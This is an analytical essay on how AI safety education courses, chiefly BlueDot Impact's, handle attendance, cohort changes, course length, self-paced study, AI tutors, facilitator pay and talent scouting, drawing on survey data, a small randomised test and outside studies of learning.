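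Even a sharp fall in absences would not have meant that more people were attending, because people no longer on the course were not counted as absent. The number of people in each call would be a better measure. The rule also did not apply to participants who came every other week, since they never missed two sessions in a row. Jones planned to track each person's total absences in future and to be stricter with people who had many without a good reason.

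The Centre for Effective Altruism lets the facilitator make the final decision on whether someone can stay on its online programme after missing three sessions. A facilitator may know that a participant has been ill, which an automatic rule cannot take into account. But facilitators may find it awkward to remove someone they know, and their standards may differ.

### Disbanding

When a cohort became too small, staff could add people to it or close it and move its members to other cohorts. For the March round, BlueDot Impact automated parts of the closing process, such as reassigning participants and notifying them. This saved staff time, but the members still had to get used to new people and often a new meeting time. Facilitators could also lose pay when their cohort closed.

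Attendance fell unevenly in the June 2024 round, and several cohorts became so small that BlueDot Impact disbanded them. Some participants and facilitators said this was frustrating. In one case, BlueDot Impact gave a cohort and its facilitator little warning and no option to continue, which Jones later called a likely mistake. He listed balancing, merging and disbanding cohorts among the main things to improve.

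Asking participants before moving them would have taken little effort. Three people who come every week and get on well may learn more together than they would as latecomers in a group of eight, and they are a better source than attendance records on whether their sessions still work. If they have arranged their week around the session, some would leave the course rather than move. BlueDot Impact had a better reason to insist when only one or two people still came, because they couldn't do most of the planned activities.

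### Flexible or stable groups

The participants BlueDot Impact interviewed during the June round had mixed experiences of switching cohorts. Some felt welcome in their new group and liked getting straight to the discussion without long introductions. Others felt less connected to their new group and were more hesitant to offer answers. One person was disappointed that their own cohort shrank as members switched or dropped out. These accounts don't include anyone who switched, disliked the new group and left the course.

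After the March round, 2% of survey responses included a complaint about other participants' attendance. One person wrote that their cohort had only two or three regulars, themselves included, and that they would have liked four to six. A cohort can have this few regulars even when every session is full, because visitors replace absent members. The participants then do not get to know one another.

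The Centre for Effective Altruism puts more weight on stability in EA Virtual Programs. To avoid disruption, it encourages participants to stay in their original cohort if they can. Those whose availability has changed for several sessions can request a new cohort by form and should hear back within three business days, which is too slow for someone who learns only the day before a session that they can't attend.

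Jones thought that BlueDot Impact had the balance about right, though he intended to keep watching it. Whether a switch harms a cohort depends on what the participant would have done otherwise. If they would have missed the week, their cohort loses nothing and they keep up with the course. If they could have come but found another evening slightly more convenient, the cohort loses a member for no good reason. The 1,052 requests include both kinds, and BlueDot Impact asked for reasons only for manual requests made late in the round. Asking everyone for a reason would have shown which kind was more common, and might have discouraged the less necessary switches.

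### New cohorts for the projects

At the end of the March discussions, BlueDot Impact put everyone into new cohorts for the project phase. It wanted people with similar projects to work together so they could give one another better advice. Attendance fell from 74% at the last discussion to 54% at the first project session and 39% at the last project session.

Facilitators blamed the dropouts on the move to new project cohorts. One told BlueDot Impact that the original groups had formed a bond that would have kept people involved, and that the project cohorts were much less engaged and lost far more members. A few participants also said they would have preferred to stay in their original groups. The reshuffle also created extra work for staff, who had to find new meeting times and answer questions from confused participants.

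However, the reshuffle came at the same time as participants had to think of a project and find about 20 hours to do it, and some would have stopped at that point in any cohort. The attendance figures also overstate the losses, because some participants met their facilitator individually instead of coming to the sessions, and others skipped sessions to work on their projects.

BlueDot Impact kept cohorts together on the AI governance course that began in April, and its early analysis suggested that more people continued into the project phase. It then did the same on the June alignment course. By then, it saw some value in mixing projects within a cohort, since participants would see a range of work develop.

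### March and June compared

| | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Attended the last discussion | 71% | 67% |
| Submitted a project | 36% | 50% |
| Submitted projects rated high-quality | 42% | 56% |
| Participants who submitted a high-quality project | 15% | 28% |

The attendance figure for March comes from Jones's review of the June round. His earlier review of the March round gives 74%, and he does not explain the difference. Attendance therefore fell by either four or seven points.

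He attributed it to the extra week of discussions in June. This is plausible, but attendance fell only from 75% to 74% between the last two March sessions, and another week at that rate would have lowered attendance by only about one percentage point. The June discussions also ran into the northern summer, when more people are away.

The rise in project submissions is larger and harder to dismiss. In March, about half as many people submitted a project as attended the last discussion. In June, it was about three-quarters as many. Late submissions probably raised the March figure slightly, but Jones expected an increase of no more than three percentage points.

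Keeping cohorts together may have contributed to the rise, but BlueDot Impact changed several other things at the same time:

- Participants had a template for their project proposal and another for the final write-up.
- Facilitators had people set goals and checked on their progress more explicitly.
- The course placed clearer requirements on participants to review one another's work.
- Participants could look at successful projects from March, whereas the March participants had no earlier alignment projects to look at.

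Any of these changes could have helped someone finish. For example, a person who does not know what a project should look like may give up even in a group of friends, and a template could help them start in any group. Jones was uncertain which changes had made the difference. The complaints about the March reshuffle are reason enough to avoid another, particularly as leaving cohorts alone is less work, but they cannot show how many of the 14 points came from keeping cohorts together.

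The rise in quality is even less certain. A high-quality project had to be new, clearly written, useful to others and directly relevant to AI safety. In March, BlueDot Impact's staff, contacts and some of its facilitators judged this. In June, BlueDot Impact advertised for judges and hired them after a short test. The new judges may have been more generous, and BlueDot Impact does not report having them score any of the March projects.

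The participants may also have differed, because BlueDot Impact had rewritten its application questions. In the March round, 27% of PhD students submitted a high-quality project, compared with 6% of postdocs and professors, so a few more PhD students would have raised the June results without any change to the course.

### A test of feedback on proposals

BlueDot Impact did separately test one part of the June project phase, staff feedback on project proposals. Participants began by submitting a proposal, and staff had time to comment on only about half of the proposals. They chose that half at random so they could compare projects with and without their feedback. Staff could not have reviewed the rest anyway, so the experiment did not deprive anyone of help.

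According to BlueDot Impact, the test covered proposals that arrived before 29 August 2024. Staff reviewed 41 and did not review the other 40. They commented in each participant's planning document and added an overall comment on how to narrow the project or make it more original or useful. Both groups still had feedback from their cohorts and facilitators. Judges later scored the finished projects from 1 to 5 on three criteria, with research quality counting double in the total.

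| | Staff feedback | No staff feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 41 | 40 |
| Submitted a project | 78% | 85% |
| Rated high-quality | 49% | 60% |
| Communication | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Relevance | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Research quality | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Total out of 20 | 12.5 | 12.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced them. With about 40 people in each group, the test could have detected only a large effect. The results are compatible with staff feedback lowering the submission rate by as much as 24 percentage points or raising it by as much as 10, so a big improvement is unlikely.

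BlueDot Impact had expected at least a small benefit and suggested three reasons for the result. Participants may already have had enough feedback from their facilitator and cohort. Staff had commented mainly on ideas, while a beginner's project may depend more on the time and skill to carry it out. Criticism at the start may also have discouraged people. The test does not show which explanation is correct. It also does not show that facilitators' feedback was useless, because both groups received it.

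During the project phase, some participants told interviewers that they did not know whether their idea was any good, because BlueDot Impact had not commented on it. BlueDot Impact had planned to hire more people to give feedback if the test showed a benefit. It concluded instead that it should either stop commenting on proposals or do so very differently.

The test also suggests when people gave up. About 81% of those who submitted a proposal in time finished a project, compared with 50% of all participants. If nearly everyone who finished had written a proposal, then roughly four in ten participants never wrote one, and only about one in ten wrote one but didn't finish. Better comments on proposals could not have helped the larger group, who left the course or decided against a project before writing a proposal.

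## 2024–2026: Five-day courses and courses without a facilitator

In September 2024, while the June round was still running, Jones suggested breaking up BlueDot Impact's long courses. The alignment and governance courses each had about four weeks of introductory material, four weeks on the subject itself and five weeks of projects. In BlueDot Impact's *Modular AI Safety courses proposal*, he estimated that they shared almost two-thirds of their content. Some people who took both had complained about the repetition.

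Jones also thought the long courses lost people before and during the course. Someone who had just missed a round might wait three months for the next one and lose interest. A long course also left plenty of time for an emergency to interrupt it, and anyone who had to stop halfway faced another long wait and then had to repeat material.

Jones proposed a self-paced introduction of five sessions that anyone could start at any time. It would have no facilitator, and extra readings and exercises would replace the discussions. Participants would have to pass a test for each session, with written answers marked by other participants or perhaps a language model. Jones saw some benefit in discussing the introductory ideas, but expected too many people to sign up for a facilitated version unless BlueDot Impact made them apply. Less than three months later, BlueDot Impact launched a facilitated introduction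 with applications and limited places.

### One discussion a day

The first round ran from 2 to 6 December 2024 and took three hours a day, according to *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course*. Transformative AI is AI that could change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. The course page, BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI*, lists 20 places.

People who already knew the basics could take a five-day "fast-track" in alignment or governance. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track* describes two hours of study a day and a 90-minute discussion with about five other participants. Applications closed on a Thursday, BlueDot Impact made its decisions by Friday, and the course started on Monday. Applicants to the 12-week governance course usually waited one or two weeks just for a decision.

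BlueDot Impact scheduled six rounds of the governance fast-track between 13 January and 28 February 2025. Each round had 20 places, for a total of 120. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track* lists rounds in eight consecutive weeks. Both fast-tracks held their final rounds in the last week of February.

A round of 20 participants had only three or four cohorts of about six, so someone who could not make their usual time had few others to join. If a participant has a one in ten chance of fitting into any other cohort, as assumed earlier, their chance of finding an alternative is 27% in a round of four cohorts and 95% in a round of 30. But a participant whose whole week was disrupted could join another round a week or two later, instead of waiting three months.

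Frequent rounds also changed how staff and facilitators could improve. A five-day course left little time to test sessions on lead cohorts, but staff could correct the plan over the weekend before the next round. A facilitator who worked every week could lead the same discussion eight times in two months.

### Twelve weeks, five weeks and five days

The long course in the table is AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*, and the 2026 column is for *AGI Strategy*, which participants can take in five days or five weeks. Each total is the published hours per session multiplied by the number of sessions.

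| | 12-week governance course, 2024 | Governance fast-track, 2025 | *AGI Strategy*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussions | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Hours of discussion | 16 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Hours of study | 16–24 | 10 | 15 |
| Total before any project | 32–40 | 17.5 | 25 |
| Project phase | 4 weeks | none | none |

BlueDot Impact rounded the fast-track's length down to "around 15 hours" and expected applicants to have taken the introduction or something equivalent. The two five-day courses together took about 32 hours, close to the total for the eight weeks of discussions they could replace. They mainly left out the project phase, during which the March 2024 alignment course had lost many of its remaining participants.

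A facilitator on the 12-week course spent 16 hours in discussions plus four to eight hours in project check-ins, about three times as long as on the fast-track. Yet BlueDot Impact said each course cost roughly £600 per participant. Both figures could be right if a small round had high fixed costs, but BlueDot Impact may have copied the number from one page to the other, as it seems to have done with the pay range in its job adverts.

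The choice is clearer in 2026 because both paces have the same hours and content. BlueDot Impact recommends the intensive to people who can clear a week. Five hours a day is hard to combine with a job, whereas BlueDot Impact had advertised the fast-track as compatible with full-time work.

BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* is even more demanding, with four to five hours of preparation and a two-hour discussion for each of six units. Participants who take it in six days therefore work six or seven hours a day. BlueDot Impact's earlier summary of its courses lists the governance course at 25 hours, and the newer page lists about 40. Longer preparation may improve the discussions, but in the six-day intensive it leaves slow readers very little time to catch up before the next day's call.

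### Who stays to the end

Whether a shorter course keeps more people depends on why they leave. In the March 2024 alignment round, attendance fell from 93% at the icebreaker to 71% at the last discussion about eight weeks later, a loss of roughly 3% of the remaining participants per week. If people leave because something comes up in their lives, the loss depends on how much time passes. A course of five sessions would then end with:

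five weeks: 93% × 0.97⁴ = 82%

five days: 93% × 0.97^(4/7) = 91%

If people leave because a session bored them or they fell behind on the reading, the number of sessions matters more than the number of days, and both versions would end at about 82%. Intensives could do worse, since someone who falls behind on Tuesday has only until Wednesday to catch up.

Missing a session also matters more on an intensive course. Participants on the fast-tracks had to attend all five discussions to earn a certificate. In March 2024, professionals missed about 19% of their scheduled sessions. At that rate, only 35% would attend all five at their usual time. People who set aside a week would probably miss fewer. But anyone who missed one had to find another cohort that met soon enough for them to keep up, while on a weekly course they would have had several days to do so.

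Organisers in Hungary have run both intensive and weekly courses. They split eight-session courses on effective altruism and AI safety into halves and advertised only the first, as one of them explains in *Consider splitting your fellowships into two parts*. Of the 82 people who finished the first half, 51 (62%) also finished the second. The share ranged from 30% for one intensive to 83% for one weekly course.

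This is weak evidence against intensives, because the organisers had run only two and the break afterwards may have caused much of the loss. According to *The hasty start of Budapest AI Safety*, participants in the Budapest intensive had to wait for a separate weekly course to reach its fifth week before they could continue. Most never continued, although their feedback had been overwhelmingly positive. The figures therefore measure how many people returned for more, not how many would finish a self-contained five-day course. Participants did say they were exhausted by the end, and the organiser now recommends doing the reading during the sessions when a course is this intense.

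BlueDot Impact has not published separate completion rates, satisfaction scores or career results for its five-day and longer courses. According to a copy of its website kept by Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, 25% of graduates report landing "impactful roles" within six months. That figure combines all formats and depends on who replied and what they considered impactful.

In 2025 BlueDot Impact invited seven people to its office for an intensive week, planned as an in-person version of *AGI Strategy*. On the first day it decided to run something closer to an incubator, a programme that helps people start organisations. Staff report in *A BlueDot incubator v1* that the group produced six documents, each setting out a problem and a possible solution, and that one participant went from a first thought on Tuesday to a compelling pitch by Friday.

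The staff had hoped to find at least one pair of co-founders, but saw on the first day that no two participants were likely to start something together. They also left too little time for planning how to carry out the ideas, and the change of purpose unsettled people who had signed up for a course. The week suggests that five days can be enough to develop an idea, at least for seven selected people who spend all day together. Participants who meet for two hours on Zoom have much less chance to do that.

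### Will they remember it?

Research on memory gives some reason to prefer the slower pace. For *Spacing Effects in Learning* (2008), Cepeda and colleagues taught more than 1,350 people a set of facts, had them review the facts after a gap of up to three and a half months, and tested them up to a year after the review. The best gap was longer when the test was further away. It was about one and a half to three days for a test a week after the review (20–40% of the delay), and about two and a half to five weeks for a test a year after it (5–10% of the delay).

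Someone who wants to use the material a year later would therefore do better to review it after several weeks than the next day. But the participants in this experiment reviewed the same facts, while each unit of an AI safety course mostly introduces new ones. Spreading five units over five weeks has this benefit only if later units make people recall earlier ones. A participant on an intensive could get much the same benefit by reviewing their notes a month later, although no facilitator or cohort would check that they had.

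Volunteers on a free course probably forget about as quickly as other people. They may want to remember different things, though, because someone deciding on a career often needs only an outline of the main arguments. The experiment tested separate facts, so the gaps it found to work best may not apply exactly to arguments.

Studies of compressed college courses are more encouraging. Many American community colleges now teach in seven or eight weeks what used to take 14 to 16. Valentine's *New Evidence and Next-Generation Questions on Shortened Course Formats* summarises preliminary findings from three studies of the state college systems in Tennessee, Virginia and California. The researchers used college records to compare students on short and full-length courses, and adjusted for differences between them. Students on the shorter courses passed more often and earned better grades, and adults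 may have benefited most.

Valentine does not give the size of these effects. Critics of compressed courses worry that students have less time to reflect. Higher grades alone would not show whether they are right, because teachers may grade a short course more leniently. The Tennessee and Virginia researchers therefore also checked how students did in their next course in the same subject, and those from short courses did at least as well as the others. Valentine still wanted direct tests of what students had learned.

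Like BlueDot Impact's participants, the adults in these studies had to fit their study around work and family. However, they were studying for credits, and students usually take fewer courses at once when terms are shorter. A participant on an AI safety intensive may not get a similar reduction in other work. BlueDot Impact also compresses its course much more, fitting five weeks into five days, while the colleges halved the length of a course and still left students almost two months. The college results are a good reason not to assume that faster teaching is worse, but they provide little evidence about a five-day course.

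### Studying alone

BlueDot Impact eventually created a self-paced introduction, *The Future of AI*, though it is much shorter than the one Jones had proposed. It takes about 90 minutes, although the launch notice, *The Future of AI Course*, gave the length as two hours. The course uses videos, demonstrations of AI systems and prompts for reflection to cover what AI can do, how it may develop over the next decade and how people can get involved. Anyone can start immediately without applying, stop halfway and return later, and everyone who completes it gets a certificate.

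A second self-paced course, *AI Foundations*, also takes two hours and teaches the basics that BlueDot Impact expects people to know before they start *Technical AI Safety*. Facilitators then don't have to explain these basics to some members of a cohort while the others wait.

People can also read the curricula of the facilitated courses on their own. BlueDot Impact estimates that the common material in the third unit of *AGI Strategy* takes an hour and a half. Readers then choose one of four threats, each of which takes another 45 to 85 minutes. The total is between two and a quarter and three hours, about what BlueDot Impact allows for a unit. Studying all four threats would take nearly six hours. Someone in a cohort could study one and hear about the others from people who had chosen them.

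*AI Governance Course [Self-Paced]*, which lists an older governance curriculum for independent learners, estimates two hours for each of eight sections, or 16 hours in total. People who took the facilitated version spent another 16 hours in discussion. Independent learners save that time, but they have no meeting to set a deadline for the reading and no partner to explain it to.

The loss of correction is harder for the reader to notice. Some participants BlueDot Impact interviewed in 2024 had relied on wrong explanations from chatbots and found out only during the session. Someone studying alone might never find out. Participants in an intensive still have a facilitator and a cohort to correct them, but they have less time to work out what confused them, and the facilitator has less than a day to read their writing before the next call.

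Many people who start self-paced courses also leave early. *Evidence-led course design* (Vladimirova, 2026) describes the University of London's audit of 16 of its most popular massive open online courses. Many learners stopped after the first few items, and in some business management courses up to 48.3% left before making meaningful progress. The university's staff mostly blamed the design of the opening sections rather than the academic quality.

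These learners are probably closer to BlueDot Impact's self-paced audience than college students are, because they can leave at any point with few consequences. But the audit did not compare the courses with scheduled versions, so it can't show how many people would have stayed with deadlines. Comparing the 48.3% figure with attendance on BlueDot Impact's facilitated courses would not help either. BlueDot Impact chose those participants from applicants and asked them to confirm a place, which removed many of the people most likely to leave in the first ten minutes.

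Dropouts matter much less in a self-paced course than in a facilitated one. If 1,000 people start a self-paced course and half leave, 500 still finish, enough to fill 25 rounds of a five-day course with 20 places, and BlueDot Impact doesn't have to find any facilitators. Those 500 will have learned less in 90 minutes than they would have in 15 hours, but some may go on to apply for a facilitated course.

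### AI tutors

Lens Academy, one of the newer course organisers, uses an AI tutor to give students some feedback when they study alone. Its founder describes the design in *We started Lens Academy*. Students read a section and explain an idea in their own words, and the tutor helps them improve the explanation. AI also marks their tests, some of which are spoken role-plays. Human facilitators, called navigators, still lead a discussion every week.

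Lens Academy wants to accept everyone and keep the cost of each additional student below $10, so its software also handles scheduling, attendance and cohort switches. At $10 each, a cohort of eight would cost $80 for the whole course. That is less than BlueDot Impact now pays a facilitator for one session, so the plan seems to depend on navigators who work for little or nothing. The tutor could make their job easier by clearing up basic confusion before the meeting.

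*Reflections on Lens Academy* is an account by a participant who had previously learned about AI safety mostly from books, papers and online posts. Studying that way, they could not reliably check whether they understood an argument, and nobody regularly challenged their assumptions. At Lens Academy, they wrote down everything they remembered from a chapter, noted what they doubted or found confusing, and then answered questions about it. The tutor commented on their reasoning and explained unfamiliar terms on the same page.

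They found this very helpful, but they also praised the weekly discussions and the partner who checked each week that they had done the reading. Any of these could explain why the course worked for them. Lens Academy built the course around one book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which it could not include on its platform for copyright reasons. The tutor may therefore have had to answer some questions without the relevant passage. Lacking the relevant text had made chatbots less reliable for BlueDot Impact's participants in 2024, though the models have improved a great deal since then.

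No AI safety course appears to have published a trial of an AI tutor or an AI discussion leader. Lens Academy's first group had 20 students and lasted seven weeks, and its founder reported what the team had built rather than how much the students had learned. With so few students, even a careful comparison could have detected only a very large effect. In trials in other subjects, some AI tutors taught effectively, while others left students worse off because they made it too easy to get an answer without thinking.

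Once Lens Academy has several hundred students, it could run a useful trial by giving the tutor to a random half of them. A few months later, markers who don't know which students had the tutor would grade everyone's explanations. All the students would keep their weekly discussion, so the trial would measure what the tutor adds to a human-led course. Testing whether the tutor can replace the facilitator would require some cohorts to meet without a facilitator.

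## 2025–2026: Monthly courses and facilitators hired as experts

BlueDot Impact kept human facilitators for its main courses, but redesigned the courses and began running them every month in 2025. In a strategy post that year, it wrote that OpenAI's reasoning model o3, announced in December 2024, had led staff to conclude that their courses were not comprehensive enough for what was coming. They interviewed more than 50 experts and set out to hire a specialist in each subject to design the course, recruit people for it and help place them in jobs afterwards.

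Most of the money for this came from one funder. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy recommended a three-year grant of $25.6 million, which is close to the $25 million BlueDot Impact reports raising in 2025. By November 2026, BlueDot Impact's home page listed application deadlines within two weeks of one another for all four facilitated courses, which cover AGI strategy, technical safety, governance and biosecurity.

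### How many people took part

BlueDot Impact wants to train more than 1,000 people a month, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Course Operations Lead*, a 2026 summary of a job there. An AI wrote the summary, but a recruiter's advert for the same job, Jack & Jill's *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, gives the same target. The advert also describes growth from 3,000 participants a year to more than 10,000.

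That annual target is easy to confuse with the "10,000+" people BlueDot Impact now reports having trained, which is a total for all years. BlueDot Impact's timeline lists this total next to 2026, although the numbers next to 2023 and 2024 each cover a single year. Other totals appear in the strategy post, BlueDot Impact's job notice *Community & Operations Generalist*, and its summary of the website.

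| Date of the figure | People trained | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 900 | One year |
| 2024 | 3,500 | One year |
| 2025 | About 5,000 | All years so far |
| January 2026 | Over 6,000 | All years so far |
| July 2026 | Over 5,000 | All years so far |
| December 2026 | "10,000+" and 12,000 | All years so far |

The total cannot have fallen between January and July, so the July summary was out of date. The other figures are roughly consistent. The 400 participants in 2022 and those in the next two years add up to 4,800, close to the 5,000 in the strategy post.

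These totals also suggest that most of the recent growth came in 2026. If the total was 4,800 at the end of 2024 and a little over 6,000 a year later, BlueDot Impact trained only about 1,200 people in 2025, far fewer than the year before. Staff spent much of 2025 redesigning the courses, which could explain the drop, but the job notice may also have included an outdated total. Between January and early December 2026, the total rose by 4,000 to 6,000, or roughly 360 to 550 people a month. That average is well short of 1,000 a month, although the latest months may have been busier.

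To place 1,000 people a month in cohorts of eight, BlueDot Impact would need 125 new cohorts each month. Jack & Jill's advert mentions a network of more than 40 active facilitators, so each would have to take on about three new cohorts a month.

### Experts instead of well-prepared alumni

In 2024, BlueDot Impact treated knowledge beyond the curriculum and contacts in the field as a bonus. Two years later, both were central to the job. BlueDot Impact now requires knowledge "that goes well beyond our curriculum" and direct experience of research, governance or fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and supporting them). It looks for applicants who have written publicly about AI safety, have worked at a relevant organisation, or are people others ask for advice. It rejects people who see the work as "low-effort passive income".

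Facilitators still have to draw out participants' reasoning through questions, and expertise can make those questions better. If a participant argues that no company would release a dangerous model because an accident would ruin the company, any facilitator can ask whether the others agree, but one who has worked on AI policy might ask what the company would do if a rival were two months behind, and then bring up a similar real case.

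In the 2024 interviews, participants called the facilitator the most useful person to ask about confusing material, which also supports hiring experts. But experts may be more tempted to lecture, and BlueDot Impact has not published a comparison of participants' ratings of experts and less specialised facilitators.

The stricter requirements also shrink the pool of candidates. If each facilitator led one cohort, 125 cohorts would require more than a tenth of the roughly 1,100 full-time AI safety workers in McAleese's estimate for 2025. Forty facilitators leading three cohorts each would be fewer than one in 25. Some qualified people fall outside that estimate, but the comparison shows why BlueDot Impact would want its experts to lead several groups. In earlier years, recent graduates of the course could facilitate as a way to learn more about the field, but many would now need to find work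 in it first.

### What facilitators earn

BlueDot Impact pays $250 for each session with a facilitator's first group and $150 for each session with any further group. For a course of five sessions with eight participants, the cost is:

first group: 5 × $250 = $1,250, or $156 per participant

second group: 5 × $150 = $750, or $94 per participant

A facilitator who leads both earns $2,000, an average of $125 per participant. The technical and biosecurity courses have six sessions, which raises all these amounts by a fifth.

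The pay for a discussion is about two and a half times the £80 paid in 2024, but the course is much shorter. In 2024, a facilitator's first cohort of seven cost £169 per participant (a little over $210), including the facilitator's training and four weeks of projects. The 2026 terms list no payment for training.

BlueDot Impact calculates the $250 as five hours at $50 an hour, with three hours for preparation and two for discussion. At the same rate, the $150 for each further group covers two hours of discussion and one of preparation. Preparation includes reading participants' exercises, and each group writes its own. With eight participants, one hour allows seven and a half minutes per person, with no time left to adapt the activities.

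BlueDot Impact can afford these rates even at its target size. If 40 facilitators led 125 cohorts of the five-session course a month, they would earn 40 × $1,250 for their first groups and 85 × $750 for the rest, a total of $113,750 a month or about $1.4 million a year. The Open Philanthropy grant alone averages $8.5 million a year. A shortage of suitable facilitators is therefore more likely to limit the courses than a shortage of money to pay them.

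Some potential applicants may not realise that the job is paid. The opportunities board labels its entry for a facilitator at BlueDot Impact "Volunteer", and an earlier entry on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board labelled the role a "Training program". Both entries have AI-generated descriptions that don't mention pay. BlueDot Impact, which pays the facilitators, gives exact rates and payment methods on its own page, so the "Volunteer" label is wrong.

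### Looking for the most promising participants

In 2024, BlueDot Impact asked facilitators to name especially promising participants after the course ended. Facilitators now look for them during the course. BlueDot tells applicants to its technical course that it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course", and that it introduces people with high potential to hiring managers and fellowship leaders. It also offers grants to participants who are ready to start a project.

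Facilitators hold individual calls with participants who stand out, introduce them to useful contacts and send BlueDot Impact a short report. In April 2026, BlueDot Impact offered $250, the same as for one session, for mentoring and talent development, without saying how many calls that covered. By December it was paying $50 a call for up to four calls per group. This lowered the most a facilitator can earn from mentoring one group to $200, but made clear how much they earn if they find only one promising participant.

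BlueDot Impact's case for scouting is that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well, so a few exceptional recruits could make a real difference. A facilitator who has spent ten hours with someone also knows far more about them than staff can learn from an application form, and application forms had been a poor guide in 2024.

But it is hard to pick out the best few from a single group. The operations job includes helping the top 5% of participants into influential roles. If BlueDot Impact assigned people to cohorts at random, about two-thirds of cohorts of eight would contain nobody from the top 5%:

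0.95⁸ = 66%

A facilitator with one cohort cannot tell whether its strongest member is exceptional or merely the best of eight. Facilitators also have some reason to name more participants, because they are paid for calls and can earn $200 by naming half the group. Naming more people would make their reports less useful to BlueDot Impact, but it would also give more participants some individual advice.

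Scouting could also change the discussion. Participants who already worry about looking stupid may find it harder to admit confusion to a facilitator who could be deciding whom to recommend. People who speak quickly and confidently in English may seem more promising than they are, while someone who thinks slowly or knows few people in the field may go unnoticed. Holding the mentoring calls outside the session protects the time for discussion but does not remove the pressure to impress.

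BlueDot Impact also wants its staff to look after everyone. In its notice for a community and operations generalist, it asks the same person to make the course excellent for all participants and to tell colleagues about the most promising ones. It argues that people who enjoy the course stay involved, meet future collaborators and recommend it to others. The two aims conflict mainly when time is short. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Program Lead, AGI Strategy Course*, a summary from autumn 2026, includes keeping the curriculum useful for top participants, and material that challenges them could be too hard for the newcomers the course is also meant to serve.

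In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, a microbiologist in Nigeria describes using the course to develop a plan for detecting disease outbreaks in places without wastewater monitoring. When a reader asked what someone would miss by studying the curriculum alone, the microbiologist recommended joining a cohort for the exchange of ideas. But the microbiologist also felt that the community was biased towards certain kinds of people and places, and said that nobody in biosecurity had found the plan interesting.

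That is one person's impression of the wider community, not a complaint about a particular facilitator, and experts may have had good reasons to doubt the plan. Still, a facilitator's introductions can help someone without contacts in the field more than someone who already works beside AI researchers in London or San Francisco.

In the 2025 Into AI Safety podcast episode *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang*, BlueDot Impact's product manager discusses how the organisation tries to reduce elitism and exclusion in AI safety. The host, Jacob Haimes, had worked as a contracted facilitator and called it "a great experience". He wrote this while encouraging listeners to apply for jobs at BlueDot Impact and mention the podcast, so it reads partly as a recommendation.

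### Separate mentors for projects

BlueDot Impact has also moved technical projects out of the main course, where many participants dropped out at the project stage in 2024. People who finish the technical course can now apply for a separate project sprint of about 30 hours, in which a mentor guides a small group. Fewer people should drop out during the sprint, because those who don't want to do a project won't join it.

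BlueDot Impact's recruitment notice, *Mentor*, requires applicants to have completed and published several AI safety projects of their own. Each week, mentors lead a one-hour group check-in and spend four hours supporting participants individually. They earn $250 a week for four weeks. For a group of eight, that would cost $125 per participant over the four weeks and give each one half an hour of individual help a week.

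Mentors have a clearer goal than facilitators. They are meant to get everyone in the group to publish their project by the end. They help participants choose an idea, find tools and set goals, and they are supposed to follow up without being asked. If attendance falls, BlueDot Impact wants them to ask participants how to make the check-ins more useful.

According to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's September 2026 summary, *Program Lead, Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, BlueDot Impact wanted a program lead to advise the sprint's top participants individually and help them get grants to change careers. The lead would also build a system to give everyone who submits a project feedback and a consistent quality rating. BlueDot Impact's 2024 trial had found no clear benefit from staff comments on proposals, but comments on finished work may be more useful. Consistent ratings would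 also let staff compare rounds, which was difficult in 2024 because the judges had changed.

### How BlueDot Impact checks quality

The operations lead tracks acceptance rates, promoter scores and dropouts. Acceptance rates have little to do with teaching. Promoter scores and dropouts are more closely related to it, but both are unreliable for a single cohort. With only five answers, one 8 instead of a 9 lowers the net promoter score by 20 points. A facilitator who leads three cohorts a month would collect enough answers for a more dependable average within a few months. A cohort can also lose two people to illness or new jobs, however good its facilitator is.

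Under rules from 2025, BlueDot Impact asks participants to arrive on time, arrange any switch in advance, and contact their facilitator to catch up if they miss a whole week. Facilitators may lose pay if their group closes, so they have a reason to keep people coming, though they have little control over participants' jobs and health.

BlueDot Impact publishes more about careers than about any of these measures, but its figures are hard to reconcile. In 2025 it counted about 1,000 graduates in high-impact jobs, a fifth of everyone it had trained. In late 2026 its home page put the share who find impactful roles within six months at 25%, while its technical course page mentioned only "100s" of people now working on making AI go well. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500. The definitions may differ, and "graduates" may exclude people who dropped out, but BlueDot doesn't explain how it counted.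 It also doesn't break the figures down by facilitator, so they can't be used to tell whether hiring experts has helped.

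## 2022–2026: Courses run by local groups and volunteers

Most local groups cannot afford anything like BlueDot Impact's rates. *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025) invited groups to join a new round of AI Safety Collab. When a reader asked whether it paid facilitators, the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) replied that it couldn't because of "funding constraints". Groups that can't pay need people who will lead discussions for other reasons, and the people they could find have varied widely from group to group.

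### Researchers as facilitators at Harvard and MIT

In autumn 2022, student groups at Harvard and MIT ran an introductory course adapted from Ngo's curriculum. More than 230 people applied, and about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly groups, an average of ten per group. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, all but one of the facilitators had done research on the topic they taught. Most were doctoral students, and some were full-time researchers. The post does not mention pay.

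The organisers had confirmed most of the facilitators over the summer, so they avoided the last-minute search Cambridge had gone through the previous winter. Few other groups could have copied them; a student organiser at the University of Southern California commented that nobody in their group had comparable research experience. The high standard also kept most of the Harvard and MIT groups' own members from facilitating, and the organisers later thought they had offered those members too little.

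Participants did all the reading during the meetings. The organisers thought this led to better comprehension and much better discussion, because the material was fresh and nobody had rushed through it beforehand. To make time for the reading, they replaced Ngo's seven 90-minute meetings with ten two-hour meetings, which raised each facilitator's meeting time from 10.5 to 20 hours. MIT AI Alignment still worked this way in 2026.

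The groups that met early in the week also served as a test for the others, much like BlueDot Impact's later lead cohorts. If they got little out of a reading, the organisers tried to replace it before the remaining groups met.

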